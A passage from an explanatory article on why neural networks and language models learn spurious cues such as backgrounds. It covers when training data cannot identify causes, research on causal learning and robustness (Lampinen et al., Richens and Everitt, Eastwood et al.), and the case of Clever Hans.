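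The extra photographs do help indirectly. The number of exceptions rises from 50,000 to 500,000, so they are harder to memorise, and the network has more examples for improving its shape detector. But a much smaller addition has a more direct effect if each species appears equally often in both settings. If the developers add one million such photographs, the background indicates the correct species in only 72.5% of the combined collection, and shape becomes the better guide. Photographs from more countries or more types of camera wouldn't achieve this if the polar bears in them still stood on snow.

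The same reasoning applies to language models. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that all three had learned accidental patterns from those examples, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model showed these patterns most consistently, but there was no other clear trend with size. The larger OLMo-2 models also still relied on grammatical patterns.

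Giving a model more time to reason doesn't reliably help either. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), language models predicted students' grades from features such as study hours, sleep and stress. With longer reasoning, some models relied less on study hours and more on features that had little or no relation to the grades, and their predictions got worse, while other models' predictions improved. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

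### Two worlds with the same training data

In some cases, the data cannot show which feature determines the labels, whatever the size of the model. Suppose every cow in a collection stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. The labels might depend on the animal's shape, or they might depend on the ground, perhaps because the people labelling the pictures were recording habitats and used "cow" and "camel" as shorthand. The pictures and labels would be identical either way.

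A learner that receives only these pictures and labels will end up with the same network in both worlds, apart from any randomness in training. Now give that network a picture of a cow on sand. The right answer is "cow" if shape determines the label and "camel" if the ground does. Each answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so on pictures where shape and ground disagree,

$$\text{accuracy if shape matters} + \text{accuracy if ground matters} = 100\%.$$

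A network that classifies 80% of these pictures by shape and the rest by ground is 80% accurate if shape determines the correct label and 20% accurate if ground does. More pictures of the same kind or more weights may change these two accuracies, but their sum will still be 100%. The split depends on the network's inductive bias, such as the preference for easily available features, which Hermann and colleagues measured.

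The argument in this form requires a perfect correlation. One correctly labelled picture of a cow on sand would rule out the possibility that the labels refer to the ground. The Waterbirds dataset includes such exceptions, so its data show that the bird is a better guide than the background. If a network trained on it still relies on the background, the problem is the training method, and a better method can fix it.

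Another version of the argument holds even when there are exceptions, because correlations alone often can't show what causes what. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a collapsed lung, and 90% of them have a chest drain, compared with 10% of the other patients. The records would look the same if drains caused collapsed lungs, with a risk of 90% for patients with a drain and 10% for those without. Counting more patients wouldn't show which explanation is right, but stopping the use of drains would. Half of the patients would still have a collapsed lung if drains are only a treatment, compared with 10% if drains are the cause.

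In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) make this point for classifiers in general. A learner can know exactly how often each feature and label occur together and still be unable to tell which causes the other without further assumptions or data from changed conditions.

### Do networks need causal knowledge?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, distinguishes three levels of reasoning: association (what goes with what), intervention (what would happen if somebody changed something) and counterfactual reasoning (what would have happened if things had been different). In a passage that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, he places deep learning at the level of association. He argues that changing the training objective can't lift a system above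 that level if the new objective still only optimises some property of the observed data, "making no reference to the world outside the data".

Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) proposed causal representation learning. According to Richens and Everitt, the aim is for models to learn the unknown causal structure behind their data, because causal relations that stay the same across settings should help a model generalise.

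The two-worlds argument supports part of Pearl's case, but it applies to every learner. A person or a causal-discovery program given only the hospital's table couldn't tell whether drains cause collapsed lungs either. Designing a network to represent causes doesn't solve this unless the data or the designer's assumptions supply the missing information.

Training data can supply causal information by including experiments. Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. The expert first changed each variable to learn its effects, then used what it had learned to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the training episodes, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In some test episodes, changing D was the best way to increase E. The agent had to run its own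 experiments to discover this, and it achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy more often than they matched rules based on correlations.

Another of their tasks closely resembles the two worlds. In training, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the reward didn't show which of these mattered. The agents also learned to predict a written explanation. When the researchers later separated the three features, agents that had learned from explanations about shape chose the object with the unusual shape. This fits the two-worlds argument, because the explanations had supplied the information that the rewards lacked.

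Lampinen and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, four worked examples of such experiments. It could then solve the task even when the right feature had never been the right one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers point out that internet text contains many reports of experiments and their results, so a language model can learn from interventions that others made.

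These results depend on favourable conditions. The training data contained an expert's experiments, the agents could experiment during the test, and the systems were small, with at most ten variables in the simple version. A network that learns from labelled X-rays has none of these advantages. It can't, for example, remove a chest drain and see what happens. A language model that can plan an experiment may still use a misleading cue when it answers a question without doing one.

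### What robustness to every change would require

Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, an agent that copes with changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its results. The proof applies to agents that know which change has occurred and whose regret, the shortfall from the best possible average result, stays low after any of a large set of changes to the variables in their environment. Such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model, and the reconstruction becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

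The hospital example shows how choices can reveal causal knowledge. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient has a collapsed lung, without seeing the patient. It knows that, with probability $q$, the hospital has stopped using drains, and that otherwise some accident has collapsed every patient's lung. If the risk without drains is $p$, the chance of a collapsed lung is $qp + (1-q)$. The best agent switches its bet to "no" when this falls below one half, which happens when

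$$q > \frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

If drains cause collapsed lungs, $p$ is 10% and the agent should switch once $q$ exceeds 56%. If drains are only a treatment, $p$ is 50% and the agent never gains by switching. An observer who finds the switching point can therefore work out which causal explanation the agent's bets reflect, even if the network contains nothing that looks like a causal diagram.

The theorem's main assumption, that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable, is very demanding. A bird classifier may only need to cope with new backgrounds, which it can do by using the bird's shape, without learning why ducks live near ponds. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have learned less complete causal knowledge.

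Their proof also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the part of the world that determines its results. This excludes the pneumonia model, whose ratings would have influenced which patients received intensive care. The researchers expect the proof can be extended to such cases. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that an agent judged only on immediate results can be optimal without learning how its actions change its surroundings, so how much an agent has to learn about causes depends on its task.

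The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model from training data that contain too little information to identify it. Their result therefore supports the view that very general robustness requires causal knowledge, but it doesn't solve the two-worlds problem.

### When a spurious feature is worth using

Avoiding unstable features can waste useful information. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) argues that a model should keep such features and adjust how it uses them in each new setting.

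In one test, a model must tell coloured handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the given label 75% of the time. Colour predicts it better in training, but the relation between colour and label changes between settings. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods try to use only shape, which limits their accuracy to 75% even where colour would predict the label better.

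The proposed method first labels new, unlabelled examples by shape alone. It then checks how these imperfect labels relate to colour, corrects for their known error rate and combines the two features. In a simplified version, colour matches the true label in a share $u$ of the new examples and matches the shape-based label in a share $m$. If the errors of shape and colour are independent,

$$m = 0.75u + 0.25(1-u), \quad\text{so}\quad u = \frac{m-0.25}{0.5}.$$

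If colour agrees with the shape-based labels 70% of the time, colour must be right 90% of the time. If they agree only 30% of the time, colour is right 10% of the time, so the model can reach 90% accuracy by predicting the opposite of what colour indicates. The model can work out which case applies without correct labels from the new setting.

The method requires shape to have a stable relation to the label, and its errors to be independent of colour's once the label is known. If the supposed shape detector also responds to colour, its predictions will agree with colour's too often and the model will give colour too much weight. The method also needs a reasonable number of examples from the new setting, so it would be little help with the first few patients at a new hospital.

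Raising average accuracy can also lower accuracy for a minority of examples. If colour predicts a digit's label correctly 90% of the time and shape 75%, the most accurate rule always follows colour. Compared with following shape, this raises overall accuracy from 75% to 90% but lowers it from 75% to 0% on digits whose colour is misleading. That may be acceptable for sorting digits, but it would be hard to defend if those examples were patients from a particular group.

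### People and animals

Animals can also learn misleading cues. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was picking up cues from his questioner. More lessons of the same kind wouldn't have taught him arithmetic, because watching the questioner already earned him the reward.

Von Osten made a similar mistake, because his horse's correct answers would have looked the same to him whether or not Hans could count. Pfungst had to intervene in the tests to find out which was true. Scientists still struggle with this problem, and Lampinen and colleagues cite continuing debates about confounding in medical research.

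None of this shows that people are as prone to such errors as neural networks. People have usually seen animals walk from one background to another, which breaks a correlation between animal and background that may remain in a collection of photographs. They can also ask questions, read explanations and try things out, which a network trained only on labelled photographs cannot do. Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence that people and animals can learn much more effectively by acting than by watching.
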